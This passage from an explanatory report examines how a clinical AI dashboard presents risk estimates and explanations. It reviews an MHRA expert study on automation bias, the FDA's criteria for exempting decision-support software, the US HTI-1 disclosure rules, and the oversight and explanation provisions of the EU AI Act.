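| On request | Earlier readings, a slider for each value, and how the developers tested the model |
| Decision | "Treat now", "Repeat the lactate test first" or "Other", with nothing selected in advance and space for a short reason |

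The screen doesn't recommend treatment, because this patient's record contains a fact that could change the answer. A recommendation would make more sense if the estimate were 95% and the hospital had confirmed that such estimates were reliable.

The seizure note appears without a click, but only for patients who have had a seizure. The slider is not on the first view because no experiment described here has tested whether it improves clinicians' decisions.

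The physician doesn't have to record her own diagnosis before seeing the estimate, because this patient's blood pressure is low and a delay could be harmful. Deciding first also didn't make radiologists more accurate overall in a study by Fogliato and colleagues.

Each part of the screen has a reason behind it, but nobody has tested the parts together. The hospital could run the behavioural test using past patients' cases, showing some physicians the screen and others only "60%, start treatment".

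### UK recommendations for medical devices

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the advice of an expert group convened by the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. Clinicians, regulators and data scientists examined three models that predicted heart attacks in 10,000 synthetic patient records. The neural network was the hardest of the three to interpret and also the least accurate. It identified 75% of high-risk patients, compared with 78% for logistic regression (a simple weighted sum of risk factors) and 83% for a random forest (which combines many decision trees).

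The group recommends choosing a simple model where it performs about as well as a complex one. Developers should have clinicians check which inputs most affect the model's output, and should document the patient groups for which it performs badly. Counterfactual explanations shouldn't suggest changing a patient's age, gender or medical history. Clinicians should have training on when to rely on the system and when to disregard it.

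Checking a model's reasons against clinical knowledge can miss errors. In one case, the neural network was 97% confident that a low-risk patient was at high risk. The explanation listed the patient's age, irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and earlier stroke, which the group considered clinically valid reasons, so a physician who checked only whether the reasons made sense would have accepted the wrong answer.

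The group also had to deal with unstable explanations, the problem Alamoudi and colleagues raise. It used LIME, which makes many small random changes to a patient's data and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Because the changes are random, two runs on the same patient can give different reasons, so the group ran LIME 20 times for each example. Developers can use repeated runs to check stability before clinicians see the display, but a stable explanation can still support a wrong prediction.

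Eight clinicians then took part in a pilot study with ten patients. They diagnosed each patient themselves before seeing the neural network's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. The majority initially disagreed with the model about six patients and switched to its answer for five of them. Judging from the published details, the majority was right about six patients at first and nine afterwards. For one of the five, however, the majority followed the model in wrongly classifying a high-risk patient as low-risk, which the regulators regarded as a sign of automation bias or poorly calibrated trust.

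That is an impressive gain on ten patients, but nobody saw the prediction without the explanation. The model was also right about four of the six patients they disagreed on, so almost anything that made them agree with it would have raised their score.

### The US test of independent review

In the United States, what a dashboard lets a clinician review can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets all four of these criteria:

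1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations.
4. It is meant to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

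FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of the four criteria. It was issued on January 29 and replaced a version from earlier that month. The guidance isn't binding, but the criteria are law. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the 2022 interpretation had attracted criticism. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists among the main changes a more relaxed reading of the third criterion that more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation.

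According to FDA (2026), software that gives one specific answer still fails the third criterion, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. A list of treatment options, ranked or unranked, meets the third criterion outright. The law therefore slightly favours showing several options, as Miller does, though a list without the evidence for each option would also meet that criterion.

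For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how its developers built and tested it, and for which groups its performance is untested or variable. FDA also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient in the output, including missing or unexpected values. To avoid overloading the user, it recommends putting the most important information first and making more detail available. The example screen follows most of this advice.

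The dashboard might still fail the test. The invented patient's data could satisfy the first two criteria, because FDA counts a single lactate result or blood pressure reading as medical information. But software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. FDA's example is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, which it regulates as a device. If physicians used the 60% estimate to decide immediately whether to treat, FDA would probably regulate the dashboard too, no matter how clear its explanation was.

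The first criterion excludes every tool that analyses mammograms, X-rays or skin photographs. Many experiments on explanations involve these tools, so those experiments provide little evidence about the slower, record-based software that the exemption covers.

FDA asks for information but has to assume how clinicians will use it. The fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, so a developer can meet it without showing that clinicians review the basis for a recommendation, or that they catch mistakes when they do. FDA says that some developers may need usability testing, but doesn't ask them to measure how often users accept wrong recommendations. Much of the information can also go in the accompanying documents, which a physician is unlikely to consult during a shift. Clinicians in Naiseh and colleagues' study skipped even explanations that were on the screen.

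The agency distinguishes two forms of automation bias, following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice appeared, and says that urgency makes the bias worse. It therefore keeps software for urgent decisions under device regulation, which seems sensible. For less urgent decisions, it assumes that people with enough time and information will judge independently, but the experiments only weakly support this assumption.

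### US rules on disclosing model information

A separate US rule, HTI-1, covers predictive models that developers supply as part of certified electronic health record systems. The federal health-IT office finalised it in December 2023. Users must be able to see 31 items of information about each model, including its purpose, the uses to avoid, its inputs and how well it performed in testing. This requirement took effect in January 2025.

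This rule concerns information and leaves the judgement to the hospital and its staff. It should be useful to a committee deciding whether to switch a model on, because the committee can check whether the developers tested it on similar patients. It is less useful to a physician treating a single patient, who needs the one item of the 31 that applies to that patient. The rule doesn't require the software to identify that item.

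In December 2025, the same office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would drop the requirement as part of a wider reduction in its certification standards. Hospitals that rely on these disclosures should check whether the rule is final, and could ask for the same information in their contracts.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many medical devices that use AI, and systems for listed purposes such as emergency patient triage, university admissions and credit scoring. The EU has since postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

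Article 13 is mainly about information. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its "deployer" (in a hospital, normally the hospital itself) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It must come with instructions that cover its accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Panigutti and colleagues, writing when the Act was still a proposal, described it as requiring interfaces that let users interpret the output. Under the final wording, a hospital could receive a manual stating that a model has no data on seizures, and the physician might never see that information.

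Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Of all these rules, this last one comes closest to regulating what users do, but it assumes that people who are aware of the bias can resist it. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, a general warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI. The article sets no minimum for how many of the AI's errors overseers must catch, so a developer might try to comply by adding a warning banner, even though a test on users would reveal much more.

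Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, someone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk purposes listed in the Act, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. A rejected loan applicant could therefore use it, while a patient whose surgeon consulted a risk calculator generally could not. Scholars have also debated whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, creates a right to an explanation, but the provision they cite concerns automated decisions, and a physician usually makes the final decision about treatment.

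An explanation under Article 86 comes after the decision, so it can't improve the physician's judgement. It may help the patient challenge a mistake, but only if the hospital knows what the AI displayed, what the physician decided and why. A log that records only overrides would not help a patient whose physician agreed with the AI.
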